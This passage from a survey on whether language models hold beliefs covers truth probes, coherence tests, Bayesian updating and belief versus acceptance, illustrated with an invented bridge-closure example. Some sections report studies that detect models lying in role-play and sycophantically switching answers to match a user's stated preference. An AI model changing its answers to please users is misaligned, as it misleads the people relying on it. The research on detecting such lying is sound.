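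The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used layers near the end of an older model. But the equation suggests a remedy, which is to train on equal numbers of plain and negated statements so that the effects of s cancel out. Bürger and colleagues did this and reached about 94% accuracy on topics absent from the training data. Their probe also worked on German translations and on sentences joined by "and" or "or". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the negation failures as a reason to judge probes mainly by how well they transfer to new kinds of data.

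Later probes still fail on statements that require more reasoning. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities did badly on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Sums with several steps were also difficult for probes to classify. All four models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements instead of their difficulty and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested.

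### Properties that coincide with truth

Negation is easy to add to a test set, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It may learn to recognize grass. Among the properties that a truth probe might detect instead of truth, they list being:

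- true and easy to verify online
- true and commonly believed
- true and acceptable to say in polite company
- true and written in the style of Wikipedia
- either true or stated in textbooks
- accepted by the scientific community

Researchers can separate truth from some of the properties that often accompany it. They can write true statements in slang to separate truth from the style of Wikipedia. They can use common misconceptions to separate truth from common belief, but only if they label the misconceptions correctly. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is at best doubtful. If researchers label such a statement "true", a probe for common belief scores better than a probe for truth.

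A truth probe may instead be detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in text. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a set of examples drawn from texts that state no facts, labeled only by whether a model assigns a continuation high probability. If a probe trained on these examples can also sort true statements from false ones, likelihood and truth are correlated in the test data, and a truth probe could be detecting either.

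A property may also depend on the situation in which a model reads a statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect what is true or what the user expects to hear. They used statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect false statements. Probes that had done very well on ordinary statements were close to chance on these, so they didn't consistently follow either truth or expectation. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well, which shows that the activations did contain the information.

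Acceptance by the scientific community is the hardest property to rule out. To separate it from truth, a researcher would need to correctly label a true statement that scientists reject or a false one that they accept. But researchers rely on accepted science for their labels, and they can't label statements about unsettled questions. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that better data can rule out some of the alternatives to truth, but not all.

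This matters most on open questions. Suppose a model believes that multivitamins do most people some good, but also represents that scientists have not accepted this. A probe for what the model takes to be true and a probe for scientific acceptance would give the same results on every statement in a normal test set, but different results on multivitamins. Someone trying to learn the model's own view could not tell from the test set which probe they had.

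### What a high score establishes

High accuracy on topics left out of a probe's training data shows that the model's activations contain information that separates true from false statements of the kinds tested. It also rules out some trivial explanations, such as that the probe has only learned which animals live in water.

Accuracy does not show which property a probe detects. Bürger and colleagues compared their probe with a standard one, a logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. Both were right about 94% of the time on plain and negated statements about new topics. The results differed when the probes were tested on replies that a model gave while playing roles, such as an estate agent selling a termite-infested house. Their probe distinguished clear lies from honest replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for the logistic regression.

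Accuracy also does not show that a probe's reading is the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. When he says a price will rise, she predicts that it will fall. Her forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he keeps buying the wrong stocks. A probe is in the forecaster's position because it is trained to match the labels using any information in the activations that helps. The uncle's purchases are better evidence of what he believes than her forecasts are, which is the reason for the use standard.

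A low score is also hard to interpret. A researcher who had looked only at the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B might have concluded that it did not represent truth, even though the middle layers gave evidence that it did. Low accuracy can also mean that the model doesn't know the answers.

For the Mill Road assistant, a probe that is right about 94% of settled facts may give "The Mill Road bridge is closed" a reading of 0.9. This could reflect a belief about the bridge, or just how often "bridge" and "closed" appear together in travel notices. One simple check is to run the probe on "The Mill Road bridge is open" as well. If that also gets 0.9, the probe has not measured what the assistant believes about the bridge. The check works even if the researcher doesn't know whether the bridge is closed. Some researchers have trained probes for this kind of consistency without using any labels (see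 "Coherence among beliefs").

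## Coherence among beliefs

Comparing a probe's readings for "The Mill Road bridge is closed" and "The Mill Road bridge is open" is a simple test of coherence. The word covers four separate demands, and a system can meet some of them while failing others:

- Logical consistency: the assistant should not believe both that the bridge is closed and that it is open.
- The probability axioms: its credences should behave like probabilities, so a high credence in "closed" requires a low one in "open".
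- Sameness under rewording: its credence should not change if "closed" becomes "shut", or if the question is in French.
- Richness: it should also have attitudes to combinations of sentences, such as "the bridge is closed and the number 9 bus is running".

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence within a single role, because an assistant that calls a bridge closed when writing a story about a flood and open when planning a route has not contradicted itself.

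Logical consistency concerns outright beliefs, and sensible people sometimes violate it. A guidebook author may believe each of the book's 200 statements and also believe that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true, but the credences behind them can be coherent. If the author is 99% sure of each statement and the errors are independent, the probability that all 200 are right is 0.99^200, or about 0.13.

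For credences, the rules for negation and conjunction are:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the credence in B supposing A is true. If the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is closed, and of 0.9 that the number 9 route is diverted if the bridge is closed, its credence in both should be 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. It follows that a conjunction can never be more probable than either of its parts.

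*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a set of credences as coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Checking one rule at a time can miss a failure. Suppose a language model's credence is 0.7 that a bridge is closed, 0.6 that the trains are late, and 0.2 that both are true. These credences satisfy the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But the probability that at least one is true would have to be 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible.

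Testing for coherence requires a rich set of credences, because credences in a few unrelated sentences can hardly conflict. Formal theories of credence assume that an agent who has a credence in a proposition also has one in its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested their supervised probes on negated statements partly for this reason.

### A guaranteed loss

Suppose that the assistant's credence is 0.7 that the bridge is closed and 0.5 that it is open, where "open" just means "not closed". These add up to 1.2. Treated as betting prices, they commit the assistant to paying $0.70 for a $1 ticket on "closed" and $0.50 for one on "open". Someone sells it both:

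| | Bridge closed | Bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| "Closed" ticket, price $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| "Open" ticket, price $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The assistant pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses $0.20 whatever has happened to the bridge. If its credences added up to less than 1, someone could profit by buying the two tickets from it instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey described the idea in 1926, and later work showed that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its credences violate the probability axioms.

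An agent could avoid the loss by refusing the second ticket, or by never betting. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve money. It penalizes credences for their distance from the truth, measured by the Brier score. For credences of 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if the bridge is closed and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it is open. The coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4 are closer to the truth in both cases, with penalties of 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every case, so an agent that wants accurate credences has a reason to avoid incoherent ones.

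Both arguments assume that the assistant has credences of 0.7 and 0.5 and then criticize them, so neither shows that it has no beliefs about the bridge. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational, or failing to meet norms of rationality, from being arational, or not being subject to those norms. A toaster is arational, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, and can be so only because they have beliefs. Concluding that an incoherent system has no beliefs therefore requires a further premise about how well its states must fit together before it makes sense to call them beliefs.

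### The unsupervised consistency probe

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used the negation rule to look for a model's beliefs, training a probe without labels for which statements were true. Few researchers would now rely on this method alone, but it is a clear test of how well coherence can identify beliefs.

They trained a probe on the activations for pairs of opposite statements, such as "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is not closed". Hess and Levine give the quantity that training minimized, where q is the reading for the statement and q′ the reading for its opposite:

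loss = (q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The squared sum measures incoherence, and is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalizes indecision by pushing the smaller reading toward zero. Some examples:

| Reading for "closed" | Reading for "not closed" | Incoherence | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
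| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The formula never refers to the actual state of the bridge, so the method needs no labels. This was attractive because a probe trained without human labels would not copy human mistakes, and researchers could train it on questions nobody had answered. But as the last two rows show, swapping the readings leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false", and the researcher has to settle that some other way.

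The more serious problem is that many properties besides truth switch when a statement is negated. Suppose a notice says that the bridge is closed, but the assistant has better evidence that it is open. A probe that detects what the notice says could give "closed" a 1 and "not closed" a 0, for a loss of zero. A probe that detects what the traveler expects to hear, or what is true in a flood story, could also reach zero loss. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind and reported that, like the supervised ones, they failed to generalize in very basic ways. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that even an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimize the loss. They also found that when the text included a character's opinion, the probe could detect that opinion instead.

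Hess and Levine suggest extending the method to larger sets of related statements, so that the readings must also satisfy rules such as the one for "or". They also suggest training several probes on different layers, because they hypothesize that a model's beliefs come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. Adding rules would exclude most arbitrary features, since an arbitrary labeling of statements usually breaks at least one rule. It would not exclude the notice or the story, because a well-written flood story can be logically consistent, as can a careful person's mistaken opinions.

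The indecision term is also questionable as part of a test for belief. Someone who thinks a fair coin is 50% likely to land heads has a coherent and sensible credence, yet gets a loss of 0.25. Hess and Levine propose several replacements that would measure how informative a whole set of credences is.

### Should a language model be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether coherence norms apply to language models at all. They start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective for that reason alone, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, and text from many sources contradicts itself. If half the websites say the Mill Road bridge opened in 1890 and half say 1910, a model that predicts both dates is doing what it was trained to do. On this view, a model with pretraining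 alone is arational, so coherence norms don't apply to it. People are different because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

Rewarding truthful answers in posttraining can make norms of coherence apply to a model's internal states. Truth becomes one of the aims of those states, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Connecting the model to the world through a camera, or choosing its training text for truthfulness, might have the same effect. But people who rank answers can reward only what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, so two people with opposite opinions may reward contradictory answers.

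To apply norms for credences, they also need a way to say what a model's credences are. They propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which ties the strength of a belief to how likely the model is to answer yes when asked "Is it the case that p?" The probability of the word "yes" alone would be too low, because a model can also agree with "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all assenting answers, as(p), and of all dissenting ones, ds(p), and ignore the rest:

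cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask the assistant whether the bridge is closed, and it gives a total probability of 0.49 to assenting answers, 0.21 to dissenting ones, and 0.30 to replies such as "I don't have live traffic data". Its credence that the bridge is closed is 0.49/0.70 = 0.7. If we then ask whether the bridge is open, and it gives 0.4 to assenting answers and 0.4 to dissenting ones, its credence that the bridge is open is 0.5. These two credences are the incoherent pair from the betting example. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave the negation rule out of their definition, so a model that breaks the rule still has credences, but breaking it counts against the model's rationality.

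This improves on comparing "open" with "closed" after "The restaurant is", because the question is about the whole proposition. But it still measures how likely certain answers are. An assistant that assents with probability 0.007, dissents with probability 0.003 and otherwise declines to answer also gets a credence of 0.7, although it answers only 1% of the time. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up given new evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. They also restrict the account to what they call revealed belief, because the account would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

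An incoherent answer is hard to interpret even when the norms apply, because it may be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of contradictory training text. In a related experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They take this as support for the idea that rational norms have some effect, but we would also expect this result from a model that only predicts text well.

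### CoherenceBench

Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is not enough. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives three different answers to the same question on three attempts, its confidence in them adds up to 180%, when the total for mutually exclusive answers can't exceed 100%.

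CoherenceBench, a set of tests by Matta and colleagues, compares three ways of measuring a model's confidence. The model can state a number, or it can judge its own answer true or false, with the relative probability of "true" as the measure. Researchers can also ask the question 16 times and see what fraction of the answers agree. In their main experiment, Matta and colleagues applied all three to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a fairly small model that reasons before it answers.

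The model's confidence in rival answers to a question should add up to 1. On 1,500 factual questions, the total for stated confidence was off by an average of 5.055, and the total for the true-or-false measure was off by 4.132, because the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers at once. Agreement among answers always adds up to 1 because it is a set of fractions, so passing this test is not evidence of coherence. On the conjunction rule, stated confidence had an average deviation of only 0.060, compared with 0.257 for agreement among answers. That low deviation was also an artifact, because when every number is close to 1, the rule requires little more than 1 ≈ 1 × 1.

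The best-known result concerns two-step questions, such as "Where was the architect of the Mill Road bridge born?" Matta and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the agreement among its answers, with and without telling it who the architect was. Naming the architect should make the question easier, but agreement fell in 31% of cases.

This figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the architect was a particular woman, and it knows she was born in Leeds, so it is about 90% sure that the architect was born there. If it then learns that the architect was somebody else, whose birthplace it doesn't know, its confidence in Leeds should fall. Its credences were coherent throughout, even though it was mistaken about the architect. Some of the drops may also be due to chance, since there were only 16 answers per question.

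Matta and colleagues say that common measures violate coherence despite appearing well calibrated. Their own figures don't fit this description well, since the calibration error was 0.251 for agreement among answers and at least 0.700 for the other two methods, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Their example of constant confidence does show that calibration can't guarantee coherence. When another model was asked to think step by step, its average deviation from the conjunction rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144, but its confidence varied with rewording about as much as before.

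A model's apparent coherence also depends on how researchers measure its credences. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on the negation rule. The average violation was 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the first word of the answer, and 0.122 when the model stated a number. A model called Jev, which outputs probabilities directly, had a violation of 0.064. Since the two methods gave such different results for the same model, a large violation may result partly from the measurement method.

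### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts. Using 30 scenarios, they asked related questions in separate chats and then within one chat. One question was whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. A model would be incoherent if it considered this more likely than a score of at least 90%.

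In separate chats, almost every model violated almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across their separate answers.

The better results within one chat are weak evidence of coherent beliefs. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 needs only to subtract it from 1. Separate chats are the harder test, because the model can't copy its earlier answers and any agreement has to come from its weights. (Whether longer conversations keep a model consistent is a topic for "Uniformity across subjects and contexts".)

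### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how credences should change. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.4 that the bridge is closed. It then sees a photograph of a barrier, which it thinks 90% likely if the bridge is closed and 20% likely if it is open. By Bayes' rule, its new credence should be

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 instead, that is too high by its own standards. An evaluator can tell this without knowing whether the bridge is closed.

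Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such departures. They compared models' updated beliefs with those Bayes' rule implied, given the models' own starting probabilities and estimates of how likely the evidence was under each of four hypotheses. They call the difference the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model incorporate evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic.

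The heuristic updates often improved performance on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. For example, barriers may be common on open roads. The assistant's 20% would then be too low, and a habit of reacting cautiously to barriers would work better than exact calculation. Alternatively, the 20% may never have reflected what the assistant relied on. In that case, the mismatch is between what the assistant reports and what it believes, and its beliefs may be coherent.

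Filbry and colleagues found large improvements when models could reason before answering. They gave each model the starting probabilities and the rules for how experiments turned out in an invented world of protein classes. Models without reasoning soon moved away from the right answer, whereas those with reasoning came close to it. When the calculation was too hard to do exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only if it could run code. This shows that the models can calculate what a coherent agent would believe, as a statistician can for a client whose opinions the statistician doesn't share.

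Their version of Twenty Questions is more relevant to belief. It compared each model's conclusions with the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted the answers so far. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger models came closer to Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.906 between consistency and the logarithm of model size.

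### How much incoherence is too much?

People are incoherent too. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, and most participants judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Nobody concluded from this error that the participants had no beliefs about Linda. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two language models combined evidence about doctors and nurses almost as well as people had in an earlier study, but the order of the questions affected the models' answers more than people's.

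Perfect coherence is too strict a requirement for belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate credences and found that, for every model and subject, at most 0.206% of the pairs it tested were exactly coherent. It allowed an error of only 0.00000001, a standard no person could meet either, so the distance from coherence is more informative than the share of exactly coherent pairs.

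Someone can clearly have beliefs even if some of them conflict. David Lewis wrote that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different beliefs guided him on different occasions, and he could give one up when he noticed the conflict. This fits Chalmers's view that quasi-beliefs need only a consistent core of behavior. Hess and Levine suggest that high measured incoherence may mean either that a model has no beliefs about the statements or that the probes failed to find them.

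One practical approach is to treat the incoherence as uncertainty about what the model believes. If an assistant's credences are 0.7 in "closed" and 0.5 in "open", its credence in "closed" can be read directly as 0.7 or calculated from its credence in "open" as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A researcher can report that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the credences in "closed" and "open" are both 0.9, the range is 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be very informative.

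Whether a range of credences is narrow enough depends on the decision. With the times from the Savage example (10 wasted minutes on the direct route if the bridge is closed, 20 on the detour if it is open), the detour is better only if the credence that the bridge is closed is above two thirds. A range of 0.5 to 0.7 includes that point, so we can't tell which route is better given the assistant's beliefs. If the detour wastes only 5 minutes, it is better for any credence above one third, so the same incoherence doesn't affect the choice.

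## Uniformity across subjects and contexts

Suppose a researcher measures a coherent credence about the Mill Road bridge in one conversation with the assistant. The same method may fail on chemistry, and the assistant may take a different view of the bridge in its next conversation. Either failure could count as a lack of uniformity, but the two are largely unrelated.

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, the method for identifying beliefs should work for any subject, including the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Whether an attitude persists across contexts is a separate question. An assistant could store facts about roads and chemistry in quite different ways and still hold each of its views in every conversation. It could also represent everything it takes to be true along a single direction, yet represent a bridge as closed in one conversation and open in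 the next, given the same evidence.

### Plain and negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared truth directions in three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam," with one topic and one sentence pattern per set. In the two larger models, true and false statements within a set separated clearly. The directions for different sets often lined up, but not always. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. The direction for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one number is smaller than another.

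Herrmann and Levinstein treat such mismatches as weak evidence against uniformity. They would count even exactly opposite directions as a failure, because a researcher would have to know a statement's subject before knowing which direction meant "true".

The mismatch shrank in later layers and in the largest model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers, and finally much the same. The two kinds of number comparison shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In both larger models, probes trained on number comparisons also classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, although the two subjects have little in common.

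The equation that Bürger and colleagues used to explain why early probes failed on negated statements also fits these three stages. The directions for plain and negated statements are g + s and g − s, where g is the general direction and s is the direction that reverses under negation. These two directions are nearly opposite if s is much longer than g, at right angles if s and g are equally long, and nearly the same if g is much longer. So a single general direction can be present throughout, even in layers where the directions for plain and negated statements look unrelated.

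Bürger and colleagues also examined how many directions a model needs to represent truth. For plain statements on six topics, one direction accounted for about 60% of the truth-related variation in LLaMA 3 8B. When they added negated statements, it took two directions to account for a similar share. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not require a third. They found similar two-dimensional truth subspaces in models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

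Bürger and colleagues claim only that the subspace has at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions from the activations, true and false statements about cities still separated, but along a direction that did not work for other topics. So the model seems to have a general marker of truth as well as markers specific to particular topics. Poulis and colleagues add that the layer Bürger and colleagues chose happens to be one where g and s are about equally strong, and they suspect that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the computation. They also found that probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from the fourth of 32 layers, while arithmetic and counting became readable much later, so no single layer is best for every subject.

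### General and local directions

Two newer studies appear to disagree about how far truth directions generalize. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones). Most pairs were below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. It concludes that truth has no universal geometry. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90, and it is much higher than the near-zero cosine expected of two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

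Ying and colleagues show that ordinary cosine similarity can also mislead. Suppose that activations vary a great deal along one axis and hardly at all along another, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and that two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is

(1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8

which suggests that they give nearly opposite readings. But the second weight hardly matters, because it has almost nothing to multiply. Weighting each axis by its variance gives (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998, so the probes in fact agree almost perfectly. In Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the variation fell within fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This undermines arguments from low cosines alone, though not the failures of transfer themselves.

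Ying and colleagues tested transfer on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind did well on the others. The researchers propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality. In support, they report that after they removed four general directions from the activations, probes trained on one kind of statement still worked for that kind but fell toward chance on the rest.

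The result for fiction makes it harder to treat the direction as a marker of belief. The same direction separated both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" from their false counterparts. Someone who knows the novel believes that Frodo carried the ring in the story, not that he really did. Perhaps the model also represents the Frodo sentence as a claim about the story. If it doesn't, the direction is too uniform to mark belief, because it lacks the distinction between fact and fiction that Shanahan's Moon and Shire examples require.

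Probes trained on the other kinds of statement did poorly at detecting what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, especially after posttraining. Ying and colleagues asked models science questions, then asked again after a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.74 on the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 on the chat version. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that posttraining moves sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the model's activations. However, an expert's opinion is evidence, so some of the switches may have been honest changes of mind, which a probe should not flag as lies.

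Researchers do not yet know how much of a model's representation of truth lies along a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines this question in 14 models from six families.

### One probe or one code

The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of data also detected sycophantic lying, so they conclude that general truth directions exist and that narrower training fails to find them. But a single probe can work for several subjects even if the model has a separate code for each. In a toy model whose activations consist of two numbers:

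| Statement | Activation | Probe trained on cities, weights (1, 0) | Probe trained on both, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, about cities | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, about sums | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, about sums | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on both subjects is always right, even though the model has no general code for truth. If the model had a third code for chemistry, that probe would miss it. Testing a probe on a subject left out of its training is therefore a better test of uniformity.

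A reasonable objection is that belief doesn't require a single internal code. Dispositionalists and interpretationists don't require any code, and even on a functionalist view, different states could play the role of belief for different topics. If neuroscientists found that people store beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic in different ways, few people would conclude that either kind was not really belief.

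Herrmann and Levinstein largely accept this. They say a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They defend uniformity as a pragmatic requirement because it makes a representation useful to researchers. Uniformity therefore depends partly on the available methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for more logically complex sentences. If researchers could use a theory to work out which layer to read for each sentence, Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform, even though the layer varied.

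The reply is reasonable, but it needs a limit. A list with a different probe for every subject is also, in a sense, one method, and any model whose activations contain the information would pass. Researchers must be able to use the rule to find where to look for a new subject before anyone has labeled statements about it. The reply also implies that low uniformity is weak evidence against belief, since researchers may just not have found the rule yet.

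### Separating belief from acceptance

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards apply to a model at a single time. They note that people's beliefs stay mostly the same from day to day, but leave open whether a model's beliefs must do the same. They think it may be fair to require some stability within a single conversation.

Stability across contexts is more useful than uniformity across subjects for telling belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that an accepted proposition can meet all four standards. It influences output, can occur in any subject, and has to fit with whatever else one accepts. They draw on Bratman's distinction between belief, which responds to evidence and holds across contexts, and acceptance, which varies with what is at stake. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the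 evidence and the stakes independently.

For the bridge, strong evidence could be a notice that the city council issued this morning, and weak evidence an anonymous post from last month. When the stakes are low, the traveler is going for a stroll. When they are high, she will miss a flight if she reaches a closed bridge and has to turn back. In each of the four combinations, the experimenter has the assistant plan her route, asks it during the planning whether the bridge is closed, and records how often it says yes. The numbers below are invented, but they show what each attitude predicts:

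| Evidence | Stakes | Answers follow belief | Answers follow acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Strong | High | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak | Low | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weak | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the answers follow belief, better evidence raises the rate by 0.6 and higher stakes make no difference. If they follow acceptance, better evidence raises the average rate only from 0.5 to 0.6, while higher stakes raise it from 0.25 to 0.85. The case with weak evidence and high stakes is the most informative, because in that case a cautious planner treats the bridge as closed without having much reason to believe that it is.

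The experimenter should record the answers as well as the routes, because a traveler whose credence stays the same will still take a detour more readily when being late would be worse for her (see "Use in reasoning and action" on such thresholds). The stakes also must not carry information about the bridge. If the traveler says that she must not miss her flight because the roads are terrible today, she has also supplied evidence. Some philosophers think that outright belief depends on the stakes, so it is worth asking for a probability too.

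Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to separate belief from acceptance, and they say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself. One way to start might be to take a truth probe's reading for "The Mill Road bridge is closed" in each of the four combinations. If the reading rose with the stakes while the evidence stayed the same, that would be a sign that the probe was measuring something closer to acceptance than to belief.

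### Fragmented beliefs

An assistant's answers might vary across contexts in ways that neither evidence nor stakes explain. For example, it might say the bridge is closed whenever someone asks about buses, but open whenever someone asks for walking directions. Adam Elga, Agustín Rayo and other defenders of fragmentation hold that one agent can have different beliefs in different contexts, because each context brings out a different part of what the agent has stored. David Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad fit this view, as does the resident who tells a friend that the bridge is closed but forgets this when planning a trip. Schwitzgebel would call her an in-between case, whereas on the fragmentation view she has the belief when talking to friends and lacks it when planning.

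Appealing to fragmentation risks excusing any inconsistency, because someone can always assign conflicting answers to different fragments. Fragmented belief differs from no belief in that it helps us predict further answers. Suppose two assistants each answer 20 questions about buses and 20 about walking routes, and both call the bridge closed in 20 of their 40 answers. The first does so in every answer about buses and none about walking, while the second does so in about half of each, depending on small differences in wording. We can predict what the first will say about the next bus, but almost nothing about what the second will say. Dividing the second assistant's answers into 40 fragments would only redescribe them, without helping us predict new ones.

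Predictability isn't enough, because an assistant might have a habit of writing "closed" after the word "bus". If it has a belief in the context of buses, its other behavior there should fit. It should conclude that the number 9 will be diverted, warn passengers about it, and change its answer after reading that the bridge has reopened. Another sign appears when someone brings the two contexts together, for example by asking for a trip that is partly by bus and partly on foot. Lewis gave up one of his beliefs when he noticed the conflict. An agent with fragmented beliefs should likewise settle on one view of the bridge, or at least treat the conflict as a problem, whereas an assistant with no view would have nothing to reconcile. (Differences between the characters that a model plays, or between separate conversations, raise the further question of whether there is only one believer, which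 "Which system holds the belief" considers.)

Fragmentation doesn't fit neatly into Bratman's contrast between belief and acceptance, since he treats dependence on context as a mark of acceptance. The two-by-two test still helps to tell them apart. A fragmented belief should vary with the topic or the kind of task, and within each fragment it should follow the evidence. For example, raising the stakes of a walk should not change whether the model believes a bridge is open.

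### Consistency as a conversation grows

It is hard to measure whether a model keeps its view as a conversation gets longer, because the model may change its answer for a good reason, such as correcting a mistake after working through the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) removes this confound by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. One such question might ask for a prime number below 10 and offer 2, 3, 5 and 7. Getting better at the problem then gives the model no reason to switch. The study compared models' beliefs before and after extending the context, and could separate inconsistency from reasoning errors and from biases.

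Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics improved consistency, but models with that training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency of belief and surface consistency do not necessarily occur together.

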